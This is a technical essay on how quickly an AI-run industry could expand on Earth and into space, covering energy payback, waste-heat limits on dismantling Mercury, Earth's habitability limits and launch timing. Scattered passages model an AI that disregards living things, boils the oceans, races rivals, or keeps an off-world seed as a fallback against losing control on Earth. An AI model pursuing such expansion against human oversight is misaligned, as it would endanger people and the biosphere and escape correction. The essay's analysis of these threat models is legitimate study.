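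The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and contains two layers of perovskite, each half a micrometre thick. Machines would unroll it on the ground and fix it with steel staples. Making a square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules. In a sunny place, that square metre would deliver an average of 40 watts, so it would produce that much energy in a little over a day. With iron-air batteries for the night, converters and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the complete system would take about ten days to produce the energy needed to build it.

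That leaves out the factories. With them and their construction delays included, energy production could double in about 16 days. In other versions of the design, doubling takes between ten days and a month, even if materials wait up to 12 days at each step between mine and panel. The payback is short mainly because the design uses so little material. In space near Earth, the same film would receive nearly seven times as much sunlight as on the ground.

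The result applies only to energy, and several of its parts are unproven. Manufacturers do not yet mass-produce solar cells with two perovskite layers, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for hundreds of hours, not a full year. Binder used Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, to estimate the lightest possible factory for each of 36 processes. He compared the ten most important estimates with present-day industries. Most were one to six times lighter, and the transport fleet was about 19 times lighter. If the factories turned out heavier than estimated, energy production would take longer to double.

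### Chips, delays and likelihood

Critics mention chip plants more often than any other bottleneck. An advanced plant takes years to build and needs machines from a handful of suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. One reader suggested that doubling the output of advanced chips every year could be difficult with present technology, even with far more money.

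Binder, posting as djbinder, answered that chip plants are a small share of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, so the economy could start building more of them earlier because they take a long time to build. He added that he had not looked into this in detail, and that chips could slow growth considerably if AI workers needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumed. In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he traces the supply chain back from chips to the plants that make them, and then to refined silicon, machine tools and dies.

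Something that makes up a small share of the total cost may still be hard to expand. Input-output tables measure dollars, and a cheap component that only one firm can make could hold up everything that depends on it. An AI on Earth would at least start with all the chips that already exist. It could also use older kinds of chips for most robots, since many more firms can make those.

Binder argues that other delays would postpone growth without preventing it. Even if new plant took a year to start working and only 30% of output went into investment, power production would double within seven years. Binder gives a similar answer to the objection that robots might never do every job. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could do it until production had grown 20-fold, and by then AI would probably have learned the task.

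He takes the same view of slow adoption, which he thinks might cause a delay of a few years. He admits that regulation could cause a longer one, but argues that a country that banned robots would fall behind one that allowed them, so some government would eventually allow them.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Fin Moorhouse's podcast with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks these analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This is fair, because the growth rates are ceilings for an economy that directs nearly everything towards growth. Whether people would let an AI run such an economy, or could stop one that tried, is a separate question. Ceilings are still useful for choosing between planets. The growth estimates for Mercury and the Moon are also ceilings, and they rest on machines that nobody has designed in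 detail, while the American tables describe working factories.

### Ores, air and water

Earth's rocks are easier to use than those of the other candidates because water and living things have already sorted them. Billions of years ago, microbes released oxygen that turned the iron dissolved in the oceans into rust, which settled on the seabed and formed most of the ore that steelmakers use today. In warm, wet places, rain washed the silica out of rock and left bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Hot water moving through underground cracks picked up copper and deposited it in concentrated ores. Coal and oil formed from the remains of plants and plankton.

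| Element | Earth's ore or fuel | Moon's dark plains | Rock like Ryugu and Bennu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 30 to 65% | 13% | 18% |
| Aluminium | 20 to 30% | 7% | Under 1% |
| Copper | 0.5% | About 0.001% | About 0.013% |
| Carbon | 60 to 90% (coal) | About 0.01% | 4 to 5% |

Iron and aluminium are common enough almost anywhere, but scarcer metals are harder to obtain. A mine on Earth digs about 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper, while a mine on the Moon's dark plains would have to dig about 100,000 tonnes of soil. The energy needed might rise even more steeply than the tonnage. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that in rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the metal no longer forms separate grains that machines can extract. The atoms sit inside ordinary minerals, so a refinery has to break down the whole rock chemically, which could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

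An industry in space could avoid much of this by using aluminium, which carries the same current as copper at about half the weight. Some bodies also have advantages over Earth. Metallic asteroids contain iron and nickel that are already metal, whereas Earth's iron ore needs a furnace to remove the oxygen. The Moon's surface is already powder, and its vacuum would be useful for making chips and thin films.

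Coal and wood are useful fuels on Earth because the air supplies the oxygen to burn them, about 2.7 kilograms for each kilogram of carbon. Elsewhere, an industry would have to extract the oxygen from ice or rock, which takes more energy than burning the carbon releases, so the carbon in an asteroid is useful as a material but not as a source of power. Carbon also removes the oxygen from iron ore in a blast furnace. The Moon has so little carbon that a steelworks there would need another method, such as using electricity directly.

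Liquid water is just as useful to industry. Copper mines crush ore and mix it with water and air bubbles, which carry the valuable grains to the surface. Chip plants wash wafers in very pure water. Cooling towers remove about 2.4 megajoules of heat for each kilogram of water that evaporates. The air also supplies nitrogen for plastics and explosives. With these resources, an AI could save time at the start by using methods that engineers already understand and equipment that factories already sell.

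### What the biosphere is worth

Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning them all would release about 39 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, or about 2.1 × 10²² joules in total. Fresh wood is about half water, and evaporating that water would use roughly an eighth of this heat. At humanity's present rate of energy use, the total would last about 34 years. Earth absorbs the same amount from the Sun in about two days.

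Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the biosphere on a square metre of Earth would release about ten times the energy that square metre gets from sunlight in a day. This is about right for land, where plants hold an average of about 118 megajoules per square metre, or about a week of the sunlight that reaches the ground. For Earth as a whole, including the oceans, the average is closer to two days of sunlight.

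The oil, gas and coal that may be recoverable hold about 2.5 × 10²³ joules, nearly 12 times as much as everything alive, and mines, pipelines and power stations for them already exist. Doubling the world's energy use for the four years in which Binder's planner is still building power plants would take about 1% of this fuel or 12% of the biosphere. In those years the AI would have plenty of fuel but too few machines to burn it and use the power. It would therefore have little reason to harvest forests for energy while it could still get coal.

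The AI might clear vegetation anyway to make room for solar panels, and then the wood would be worth burning. If power stations turned 35% of the heat into electricity, the plants on an average square metre of land would yield about 41 megajoules. The thin-film system, including its batteries and power line, takes about 24 megajoules per square metre of panel to make, so the vegetation could supply more than enough energy to build the panels that replaced it. After losses in the batteries and the line, each square metre of panel would deliver about 26 watts and match the vegetation's output within about 18 days.

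The biosphere could supply very little of the material for a swarm. A sphere of absorbing statites at Earth's distance from the Sun would need about 400,000 times the mass of all the carbon in living things. The sphere would take less than 60 microseconds to absorb as much energy as the whole biosphere contains.

Earth's advantages are greatest in the first few years, when an AI has little power and few machines and no other body offers anything comparable. Its ores, air and existing factories would stay useful after that, until Earth could not shed enough heat for further growth or industry elsewhere overtook them. The energy needed to lift anything off the planet would be a disadvantage throughout.

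## How fast waste heat lets a body be taken apart

Nearly all the energy that mines, refineries and power lines use ends up as heat, and a planet without air can lose heat only by radiating it into space. In the early years of the 31-year plan, Mercury could easily radiate this heat away. Near the end, the power beamed to the planet would pass 10²⁴ watts, according to a graph of Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation. Each square metre of Mercury's surface would then receive about 13 gigawatts, the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. Only a tenth of that power would lift material, and most of the rest would heat the ground and the machines.

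The *Stefan-Boltzmann law* gives the most heat that a surface can radiate:

P = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × A × T⁴

Here P is the power in watts, A is the area in square metres and T is the temperature in kelvin. Because P is proportional to T⁴, a surface twice as hot radiates 16 times as much. Mercury's surface area is about 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres. If 90% of 10²⁴ watts became heat there, the surface would have to reach about 21,000 kelvin, which is more than three times the temperature of the Sun's surface and well above the temperature at which any machine would evaporate.

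### How long it would take

Taking Mercury apart requires at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules of lifting work. That energy leaves with the material, so only the machines' waste heat warms the planet. In a 2026 analysis, thequantummilkman assumed that the machines would produce one joule of waste heat for every joule of lifting work. At 2,000 kelvin, Mercury radiates 6.8 × 10¹⁹ watts, so the machines could do lifting work at the same rate. The job would then take 2.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 840 years.

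| Surface temperature | Heat Mercury can radiate (W) | Time to dismantle it | Effect on materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 K | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | About 500,000 years | Too hot for ordinary electronics |
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 13,000 years | Steel has lost most of its strength |
| 2,000 K | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ | 840 years | Iron and most rock have melted |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 170 years | Iron is close to boiling |
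| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 52 years | The most heat-resistant solids are melting |

Disassembly takes so long at 500 kelvin partly because sunlight alone takes up more than half of the surface's capacity to radiate heat at that temperature. At 1,000 kelvin and above, sunlight makes little difference.

The times in the table are based on Mercury's full surface area, but the planet would shrink as it was taken apart and so radiate less heat. Accounting for this makes every time five thirds as long, so 840 years becomes 1,400.

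Better machines would shorten the work considerably. If a fraction η of the power does the lifting, the waste heat is (1 − η)/η joules for every joule of lifting work, and the dismantling time changes in the same proportion:

| Share of power that lifts material | Time at 1,000 K | Time at 2,000 K | Time at 3,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the 31-year plan) | 120,000 years | 7,600 years | 1,500 years |
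| 50% | 13,000 years | 840 years | 170 years |
| 90% | 1,500 years | 93 years | 18 years |
| 99% | 140 years | 8.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 99.9% | 13 years | 10 months | 2 months |

To remove nearly all of Mercury in four years, as the 31-year plan requires, the machines would need an average of 1.4 × 10²² watts for lifting alone. They would have to put 99.5% of their power into lifting to stay at 2,000 kelvin, and 99.97% to stay at 1,000 kelvin.

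The heat limit would take effect after roughly two decades, when less than a ten-millionth of the planet had been launched. Only a fixed amount of material could then leave Mercury each year, however much power the collectors supplied, so growth would become linear, as it does for Smith's Mars swarm with a single mass driver. By then, the collectors would supply more than 200,000 times as much power as humanity uses.

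An industry powered only by the sunlight falling on Mercury would never reach this limit, even if panels covered the whole planet. Mercury receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, not the 6.5 × 10¹⁵ watts that thequantummilkman gives. At 1,000 kelvin, its surface can radiate 25 times the power it receives.

### Larger and smaller bodies

The same calculation, with as much waste heat as lifting work, gives very different times for other bodies:

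| Body | Radius (km) | Time at 1,000 K | Time at 2,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres | 470 | 15 years | 11 months |
| Moon | 1,737 | 1,800 years | 115 years |
| Mercury | 2,440 | 13,000 years | 840 years |
| Mars | 3,390 | 19,000 years | 1,200 years |
| Venus | 6,052 | 190,000 years | 12,000 years |
| Earth | 6,371 | 270,000 years | 17,000 years |

Earth's times use its actual binding energy, about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which takes account of its dense core.

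For bodies of the same density, the time needed to take one apart grows with the cube of its radius. A body twice as wide has eight times the mass, and each kilogram takes four times as much energy to remove, so the total work is 32 times as great. The surface that sheds the heat is only four times as large, so the job takes eight times as long. Earth's radius is 2.6 times Mercury's, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between 840 years for Mercury and 17,000 for Earth. Ceres takes less time than Mercury both because it is smaller and because it is less than half as dense.

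Jupiter, the body Dyson used for his energy calculation, would take about 1.1 million years to take apart if its waste heat were radiated at 2,000 kelvin. The Sun radiates Jupiter's binding energy, about 2 × 10³⁶ joules, in roughly 170 years (Dyson's 800 years came from a higher estimate, 10³⁷ joules), but Jupiter could not shed the waste heat nearly that quickly. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) guesses that building a sphere of Jupiter's mass would probably take much longer than a thousand years, citing cathedrals and the Great Wall of China, which took between a hundred and a thousand years. The heat limit supports this guess far more strongly than the comparison with old buildings.

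The figures for Ceres are too optimistic because they count only the waste heat from lifting. On a small body, other work produces more heat than lifting. Lifting an average kilogram off Ceres takes 0.08 megajoules and crushing a kilogram of rock as finely as a copper mine does takes around 0.05, but the Mercury plan allows 81 megajoules per kilogram for refining and losses. If machines used that much energy per kilogram on Ceres, its surface would take about 960 years to radiate the heat at 2,000 kelvin. Ceres is also partly ice, which would turn to vapour at far lower temperatures. At the melting point of ice, water molecules move at about 570 metres a second on average, faster than Ceres's escape speed of about 520, so much of the water would drift away.

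An industry on Ceres would therefore do better to launch raw rock and refine it in space. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) points out that energy can be collected, used and radiated away in different places. It also says that factories using the Sun's whole output would need a radiating area equal to that of a sphere with a radius of Earth's distance from the Sun to radiate their waste heat at 255 kelvin. The Stefan-Boltzmann law requires nearly six times that area, a sphere about 2.4 times as wide. Radiators in open space can be as large as the available material allows, so they are not limited by a planet's fixed surface area.

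### The argument over melting

A reader of Armstrong and Sandberg's paper raised the objection online in 2019, asking how Mercury would receive so much power. The reader calculated that with 10²⁴ watts and machinery that was 90% efficient, the planet would have to reach about 7,000 kelvin. The correct figure is about 12,000 kelvin; 7,000 would be right for 10²² watts of waste heat, or 99% efficiency.

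The reader's other estimates were closer. They wrote that to keep silica from boiling, the machinery would have to be more than 99.98% efficient, or the power would have to stay below about 10²⁰ watts. Silica boils at a little over 3,200 kelvin, so an efficiency of 99.96% would be enough. To keep the planet from melting at all, they set a limit of 10¹⁹ watts. If all of that became heat, the surface would reach about 1,240 kelvin, just below the temperature at which most volcanic rock starts to melt. The reader did not think the problem ruined the plan, writing that it "'only' means the whole process takes a few orders of magnitude longer."

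In a later discussion, another critic argued that the plan broke the second law of thermodynamics. Mirrors and lenses cannot make sunlight more intense than it is at the Sun's surface. If they could, they could heat an object above the Sun's temperature, and an engine running between the two would produce work from nothing. The critic concluded that Mercury could receive at most about 10¹⁵ watts, a billionth of what the plan needs.

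The principle is correct, but the number is too low by a factor of several million. The most power that mirrors could deliver to Mercury is the Sun's output multiplied by the square of the ratio of Mercury's radius to the Sun's. The Sun's radius is only about 285 times Mercury's, not half a million times as the critic claimed, so the limit is about 4.7 × 10²¹ watts. That much power would heat the whole planet to about 5,800 kelvin, the temperature of the Sun's surface.

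Sandberg replied that the plan's collectors would turn sunlight into electricity and send it as microwaves to antennas on Mercury, which would convert it back into electricity, instead of using mirrors to shine sunlight at the planet. The limit on mirrors does not apply here, because the collectors lose part of the energy as heat in space and send on only the useful part. Wright gives radio waves as an example of energy that can leave a Dyson sphere as work, with very little of the disorder that heat carries. Similarly, an electric furnace powered by solar panels can in principle become hotter than the Sun.

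The power could therefore reach Mercury, but the planet would still have to shed the waste heat. The critic argued that this would take radiators with a billion times Mercury's surface area, but radiating 10²⁴ watts at 1,000 kelvin would take about 240,000 times Mercury's area. That is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ square metres, nearly three times the surface area of the Sun but less than a thousandth of the area of a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance.

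Sandberg accepted that removing waste heat was "by no means trivial" and could slow mining that was too concentrated in one place.

### Ways round the limit

Launching material with almost no waste would help most. In the part of their paper on launching probes to other galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg say that electromagnetic launchers with superconducting coils could in theory approach 100% efficiency, though they assume only 50%. Superconductors carry current without loss, but at normal pressure the best ones work only below about 150 kelvin. On a planet at 1,000 kelvin, removing each joule of heat that leaked into the coils would take at least 5.7 joules of work, and all of that energy would end up as heat on the planet. The best laboratory antennas for receiving microwave power also lose about a tenth of it, so even with a perfect launcher, dismantling Mercury at 2,000 kelvin would take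 about 93 years.

thequantummilkman expects the receivers to be the hottest equipment of all, and doubts that any material could stay solid at such temperatures and still convert power efficiently. Refrigerators would not solve this, because each has a hot side that could melt too. The essay also considers launching from tungsten barges floating on lava, but expects that each fix would need more machines and waste more energy.

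Mercury could absorb some of the heat itself. thequantummilkman calculates that the Sun's full output would warm the whole planet by more than one kelvin a second and melt it within a few hours, though by the essay's own figures melting would take only about 15 minutes. Heat spreads only about 25 metres through rock in ten years, so machines would have to carry it down. Even then, warming all of Mercury by 1,000 kelvin would absorb only about 1.6 × 10²⁹ joules, or 9% of the planet's binding energy. That equals the waste heat from launching the whole planet with launchers that were 92% efficient.

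Machines could instead use cold rock as a coolant just before launching it, so that the waste heat left with the cargo. Each kilogram would carry away about half a megajoule for every 1,000 kelvin of warming, and none of that heat would have to be conducted into the ground. This looks more promising than burying the heat, but it works less well for the core, which is already hot. Moving so much material would also remain a problem. A four-year dismantling would remove about 120 tonnes an hour from each square metre of the original surface, and lifting it would take some 190 megawatts per square metre.

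Radiators above the planet would add area. thequantummilkman suggests hanging them from *orbital rings*, bands of fast-moving material that circle a planet and hold up stationary platforms by magnetism. With 90% efficient launchers, the four-year schedule would produce about 1.5 × 10²¹ watts of waste heat. Radiating that heat at 1,000 kelvin would take an area about 360 times Mercury's surface. Panels packed close to the planet would block one another's heat, so the structure would have to extend to about 19 times Mercury's radius, or 47,000 kilometres. The radiators would need little of Mercury's mass, and the hard part would be pumping the heat up to them.

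Some proposals would let the surface melt or boil. thequantummilkman notes that the Sun's full output would heat Mercury to 97,000 kelvin, at which iron atoms would average about six kilometres a second, well above the planet's escape speed of 4.25. thequantummilkman suggests doing this with mirrors, but by the second-law argument mirrors could not heat Mercury above about 5,800 kelvin, where iron atoms average only 1.5 kilometres a second. Lasers or microwave beams could heat it further, but most of the swarm would have to exist already. The AI would then have to catch the escaping atoms before they scattered around the solar system.

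With explosions, machines would not have to survive on a hot surface. After each blast, the ground could be hotter than any launcher could bear, so it would lose heat faster, and the machines would return once it had cooled. thequantummilkman imagines shaped charges of antimatter. Even if all the energy went into lifting material, dismantling Mercury this way would take about ten billion tonnes of antimatter, and physicists have made only billionths of a gram.

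The essay also considers moving the heat off the planet. Machines would toss material a few hundred metres up, where a heavy satellite passing just above the surface would catch it. The collision would heat the satellite, which could cool in space. A kilogram of rock caught at escape speed releases about nine megajoules, roughly enough to vaporise it, so each satellite would need around a hundred times the mass of its catch to warm by only a hundred or two hundred kelvin. If each made one pass a day, the fleet for a four-year dismantling would need about 7% of Mercury's mass. The essay leaves open how the satellites would survive and how quickly they could return.

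Spinning Mercury until it flew apart looks much worse. thequantummilkman estimates that shining all the Sun's light on one edge of the planet would bring the equator to escape speed in about 11 years. But light gives very little push for its energy, and whatever the surface absorbed would heat it. Even if the surface reflected 99.9% of the light, Mercury could radiate away the rest at 2,000 kelvin only if the light were less than a five-thousandth of the Sun's output. The spin-up would then take tens of thousands of years.

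Hitting Mercury with Ceres would lift some material immediately. If Ceres fell inwards from its present orbit and struck Mercury from behind, it would arrive at about 16 kilometres a second with 1.2 × 10²⁹ joules, about 7% of Mercury's binding energy. That could free only about 4% of the planet, even if none of the energy became heat. Reversing Ceres's direction for a head-on collision would release about three times Mercury's binding energy, but it would require a velocity change of 27 kilometres a second, which would use up most of Ceres's mass as propellant. thequantummilkman also asks whether dismantling Ceres itself would be simpler. It would be for thin collectors, since a sphere of absorbing statites at Mercury's distance needs only 3% of Ceres's mass.

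### Thin collectors

The heat limit would matter much less for a swarm of thin collectors, because the swarm would need so little material. Removing a small fraction α of a planet takes about (5/3)α of its binding energy, according to thequantummilkman, because the outermost material is the hardest to lift. A swarm weighing 10²⁰ kilograms would use 0.03% of Mercury, or a layer of rock about 450 metres deep. If launching the swarm produced as much waste heat as lifting work, it would take about seven years with Mercury at 1,000 kelvin.

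| Swarm at Mercury's distance | Mass lifted (kg) | Time at 1,000 K | Time at 2,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing statites, 0.77 g per m² | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.2 years | 7 weeks |
| Collectors of 2.4 g per m² | 10²⁰ | 7 years | 5 months |
| Iron film, 7.9 g per m² | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 22 years | 17 months |
| Bradbury's assumption, 1 kg per m² | 4.2 × 10²² | 2,700 years | 170 years |
| The 31-year plan, 3.92 kg per m² | 3.3 × 10²³ | 13,000 years | 840 years |

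The times in the first four rows hold only if every kilogram lifted becomes part of a collector. If half the rock were useless, they would roughly double.

The refining would still have to happen in space. At 81 megajoules per kilogram, refining 10²⁰ kilograms on Mercury would keep the planet's surface at 1,000 kelvin for about 60 years. Refining it in orbit over seven years would take radiators with about two thirds of Earth's surface area, but at a kilogram per square metre, they would have only a few millionths of the swarm's mass.

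The time needed to launch a thin swarm hardly depends on the size of the body it comes from. The energy needed to lift a kilogram grows with the square of the radius, and so does the surface area that sheds the heat, so the two effects cancel and the time depends only on the body's density. With the whole surface radiating at 1,000 kelvin, launching 10²⁰ kilograms would take about seven years from Earth or Mercury, about four from the Moon and a little under three from Ceres. On Earth, this would boil the oceans, and an AI that wanted to avoid that would have to launch much more slowly to protect the climate.

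Asteroids still have the advantage of being numerous, since ten similar bodies can shed ten times as much heat as one. thequantummilkman proposes using Mercury until it can take no more power, then sending the fleet built there to mine the belt. But an AI that wanted heavy collectors would soon use up the belt and have to return to the planets and wait for them to cool.

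## When leaving Earth beats growing on it

Earth absorbs less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that wanted much more energy would eventually have to expand into space. The best time to leave depends on how fast industry can grow on Earth, how long the journey takes and how much the AI can send. Sending the first machines takes little energy, while moving enough rock to build a swarm of solar collectors takes an enormous amount. People often confuse the two when they argue about how hard it is to escape Earth's gravity.

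### Lifting a seed and lifting a planet

A seed of a million tonnes would be 2,000 times as heavy as Armstrong and Sandberg's upper bound for a seed's mass. The world's steelworks produce that much metal in less than five hours. Lifting it out of Earth's gravity would take at least 6.3 × 10¹⁶ joules, which humanity uses in about 52 minutes.

Rockets need several times more energy. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), SpaceX's Starship would burn about 4,500 tonnes of methane and oxygen to put 150 tonnes into low orbit, or roughly 330 megajoules per kilogram of cargo. Landing the seed on the Moon would require putting about four million tonnes into low orbit, most of it propellant, and landing it on Mercury by the direct route would require about 38 million. The launches would use about 18 hours of humanity's energy supply for the Moon and a week of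 it for Mercury. The number of flights is a bigger obstacle, at about 26,000 for the Moon and 250,000 for Mercury.

Taking the whole Earth apart would require 4,000 trillion times as much energy as lifting the seed, or about 400 billion years of humanity's present energy use. Lifting enough of Earth to make even the thinnest swarm, a sphere of absorbing statites at Earth's distance from the Sun, would take 22 million years at that rate, or 36 seconds with the Sun's full output.

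Earth's gravity is a reason to get most of a swarm's material elsewhere, but hardly a reason to delay sending a seed, which has to come from Earth whichever body the AI mines next.

### How much room Earth has

Growing from humanity's energy use to the Sun's full output would take roughly 44 doublings. Almost 13 of them would fit within the 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that Earth absorbs. The other 31 or so would have to happen in space, even if the AI used all of that sunlight.

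Far fewer doublings are possible if Earth is to stay habitable. Waste heat from human energy use now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024). That hardly matters yet, since human-made greenhouse gases add about 2.7 watts per square metre of warming. After six doublings, however, waste heat would be about 2.4 watts per square metre, or 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

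Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming with a simple balance between the heat that Earth receives and the heat that it radiates. If Q is the waste heat per square metre and F the absorbed sunlight per square metre (about 238 watts), the surface temperature rises from T₀ to:

T = T₀ × (1 + Q/F)^¼

The table applies this formula to Earth's present average surface temperature of 288 kelvin. The descriptions of the 6, 12 and 42 kelvin rises come from research that Balbi and Lingam cite.

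| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today | Warming | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 0.7 K | Comparable to today's greenhouse warming |
| 9% | 9 | 6 K | Possible collapse of global biodiversity |
| 18% | 10 | 12 K | Much of Earth too hot for people and other mammals |
| 72% | 12 | 42 K | Earth may begin losing its oceans to space |
| 100% | 12.5 | 54 K | Far too hot for nearly all animals and plants |

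The formula probably understates the warming, because a hotter atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. By the usual estimates of how the climate responds, the warming in the first row would be nearly 2 kelvin. The formula gives the temperature at which Earth would eventually settle, but an industry that doubled every two weeks could reach the energy use in the last row before the oceans had warmed much. If winds and currents spread all its heat through the top 100 metres of the sea, the water would be about 1.4 kelvin warmer by then. If energy use then stayed at that level, the water would at first warm by another kelvin about every two weeks.

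Balbi and Lingam find that a civilisation whose energy use grew by about 1% a year would make its planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. An industry that doubled every year would do so in about 12 years.

The heat added to Earth also depends on the energy source. Coal, fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in matter, and a power beam from space brings in energy that would have missed Earth. Most of the light that a solar panel on the ground catches would have warmed the ground anyway, so the panel adds heat only from light that the ground would have reflected.

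Balbi and Lingam calculate that, on a planet as reflective as Earth, a perfectly black panel that turned all its light into electricity would add 0.3 joules of heat for every joule it supplied. Real panels add more. A panel that reflects a tenth of the light and converts a fifth of it, on land that used to reflect a fifth, adds about half a joule of heat per joule of electricity. A fusion or coal plant that converts 40% of its heat to electricity adds 2.5 joules. Power beamed from space adds one joule plus the losses at the receiver, so it can add slightly less heat than panels on pale desert sand, which add about 1.25 joules.

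Solar panels could not remove the limit either, because covering all of Earth in perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 kelvin, according to the same formula.

An AI that was indifferent to living things could ignore these limits, but its machines would still need cooling. At 400 kelvin, somewhat above the boiling point of water, Earth's surface could radiate at most 7.4 × 10¹⁷ watts. Subtracting the sunlight leaves room for about 15 doublings from today's energy use. The real number would be lower because steam from the oceans would trap heat. Ignoring the climate would gain the AI at most nine doublings beyond the 1% limit. That would be nine more years of growth for an industry that doubled every year, but only about four months for one that doubled every two weeks.

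### Counting travel time in doublings

A small model shows how these limits interact with travel time. Suppose a seed that can use s watts leaves Earth now. Flight and set-up take a time t, after which the new industry doubles every d. It reaches a capacity of C watts after a time:

T = t + d × log₂(C/s)

With the same power per tonne as NASA's lunar factory, a million-tonne seed would use about 17 gigawatts, or about 1/1,200 of humanity's energy use. That puts the seed ten doublings behind Earth before it leaves. The table assumes that flights take the least-energy routes, that setup takes as long as one doubling, and that the new site then grows as fast as Earth does.

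| Doubling time | Destination | Flight and set-up | Doublings missed on the way | Time to match the sunlight Earth absorbs | Time to match the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Moon | 1.0 years | 1 | 23.8 years | 55 years |
| One year | Mercury | 1.3 years | 1.3 | 24.1 years | 56 years |
| One year | Ceres | 2.3 years | 2.3 | 25.1 years | 57 years |
| Two weeks | Moon | 19 days | 1.4 | 11 months | 2.1 years |
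| Two weeks | Mercury | 4 months | 8.5 | 14 months | 2.4 years |
| Two weeks | Ceres | 16 months | 35 | 26 months | 3.4 years |

The last column leaves out everything that might slow an industry in space, including the heat limits on mining a single body, so it shows only how much the choice of destination matters. If the industry doubles every year, the destination hardly matters. The trip to Ceres sets growth back by only a little over one doubling more than the trip to the Moon, and stronger sunlight or better ore could easily make up for that.

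If industry on Earth doubles every two weeks, it could double more than seven times while a ship flies to Mercury. A ship that just missed its departure date would wait 116 days for the next one, long enough for another eight doublings. But the faster Earth's industry grows, the sooner heat forces it to stop. It would pass the 1% heat limit after about 12 weeks, three weeks before the ship reached Mercury. After about six months, its heat output would match the sunlight that Earth absorbs, while a ship bound for Ceres would still have ten months to fly.

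Fast growth also favors faster ships, because arriving one doubling time sooner is worth as much as bringing a seed twice the size. If the industry doubled every two weeks, it would be worth using twice as much propellant per kilogram landed to arrive more than two weeks earlier. Even with yearly doubling, an eight-year route like BepiColombo's would be a poor choice, because a seed 200 times lighter sent by the direct route would do about as well.

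The departure date doesn't affect the finishing date as long as Earth and the new site grow at the same rate and the seed is always the same share of Earth's industry. If industry doubles every year, for example, an AI that waits a year can send a seed twice as large, which makes up for the lost year. Once growth on Earth stops, each further year of waiting delays the finish by a year.

The AI could also send a larger share later. An industry that used as much power as Earth absorbs could launch a seed of about 70 billion tonnes, 1% of its own capacity, in four days using a tenth of its power and efficient launchers. The larger share would save about three and a half doublings compared with the million-tonne seed.

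The new site might grow faster than Earth, as advocates of Mercury expect. If it doubled every six months while Earth doubled every year, the million-tonne seed would overtake Earth after about 11 years on the Moon, 12 on Mercury and 14 at Ceres. Earth would use as much power as it absorbs from the Sun after about 12 and a half years. So even a site that grew twice as fast would start so small that it would overtake Earth only around the time Earth had to stop growing anyway. Leaving early becomes much more attractive if something else slows growth on Earth, such as a shortage of chips or resistance from people.

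### Racing for the Sun

The model assumes that the AI has no rivals. An online debate about who might control the solar system's resources has focused on how rivalry would change the timing. The writer who began the debate argues that a country or company that was weak on Earth could still win by starting a swarm first. Growth can continue much further in space than on Earth, and a swarm that is a thousandth complete needs only ten more doublings.

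On the writer's assumptions, someone who spent $500 million launching the first collectors would have about 80 times that collecting area after four years. A rival who began then would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The writer also suggests that the leader could build nearer to the Sun and shade everyone else's collectors. A swarm might pass for a mining business for years, the writer suggests, but there is only about a 20% chance that anyone could hide one, and not for long.

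One participant replied that growth in the whole economy matters more than growth in the swarm. Anyone with machines that can copy themselves in space would presumably also have machines that can do so on Earth, and nobody would wait a year to use them. The participant also calculated that a colony of a million tonnes that doubled every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. That is correct arithmetic, since the job takes 48 doublings, but the participant acknowledged that it leaves out waste heat. Half the planet would have to leave in the last month, and Mercury could not shed the heat nearly that fast at any temperature machines could survive.

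Another participant thought that growth on Earth alone might settle who was in charge before anyone needed to go to space. That is plausible if growth is fast. If industry doubles every two weeks, a 12-week lead is six doublings, so the leader's industry would be 64 times as large as that of a rival that started at the same size. If it doubles every year, the same lead would make the leader's industry only about 17% larger, and the contest could easily continue into space.

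The $40 billion gap also looks less decisive beside Earth's economy. Forethought estimates that one large data centre costs about that much over five years. A government could find the money, although building and launching the collectors quickly would be harder. Thin structures in space are also easy to damage, so one reader expected an AI on Earth to have the advantage until a swarm had grown much larger.

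Rivalry would probably make an AI grow as quickly as possible on Earth while sending seeds out early. A million-tonne seed would take up less than a thousandth of Earth's industry, though the launches would take considerably more. An early seed would also give the AI a fallback if it lost control of the industry on Earth.

### Data centres in orbit

The first practical test of Earth against space is already under way in computing. Chips are well suited to space because their output weighs nothing and can be sent by radio or laser. UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million of its Starmind satellites. SpaceX must have 100,000 in orbit by November 2035 and all of them by November 2040, and Musk expects launches to begin in the third quarter of 2027. Google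 launched an experimental satellite for a similar project in October.

The main advantage of leaving Earth is sunlight. Forethought estimates that a panel in an orbit along the line between day and night would produce three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. It would also need almost no batteries, and its operators would not have to wait years for a grid connection. The drawback is the launch cost, currently about $1,500 a kilogram.

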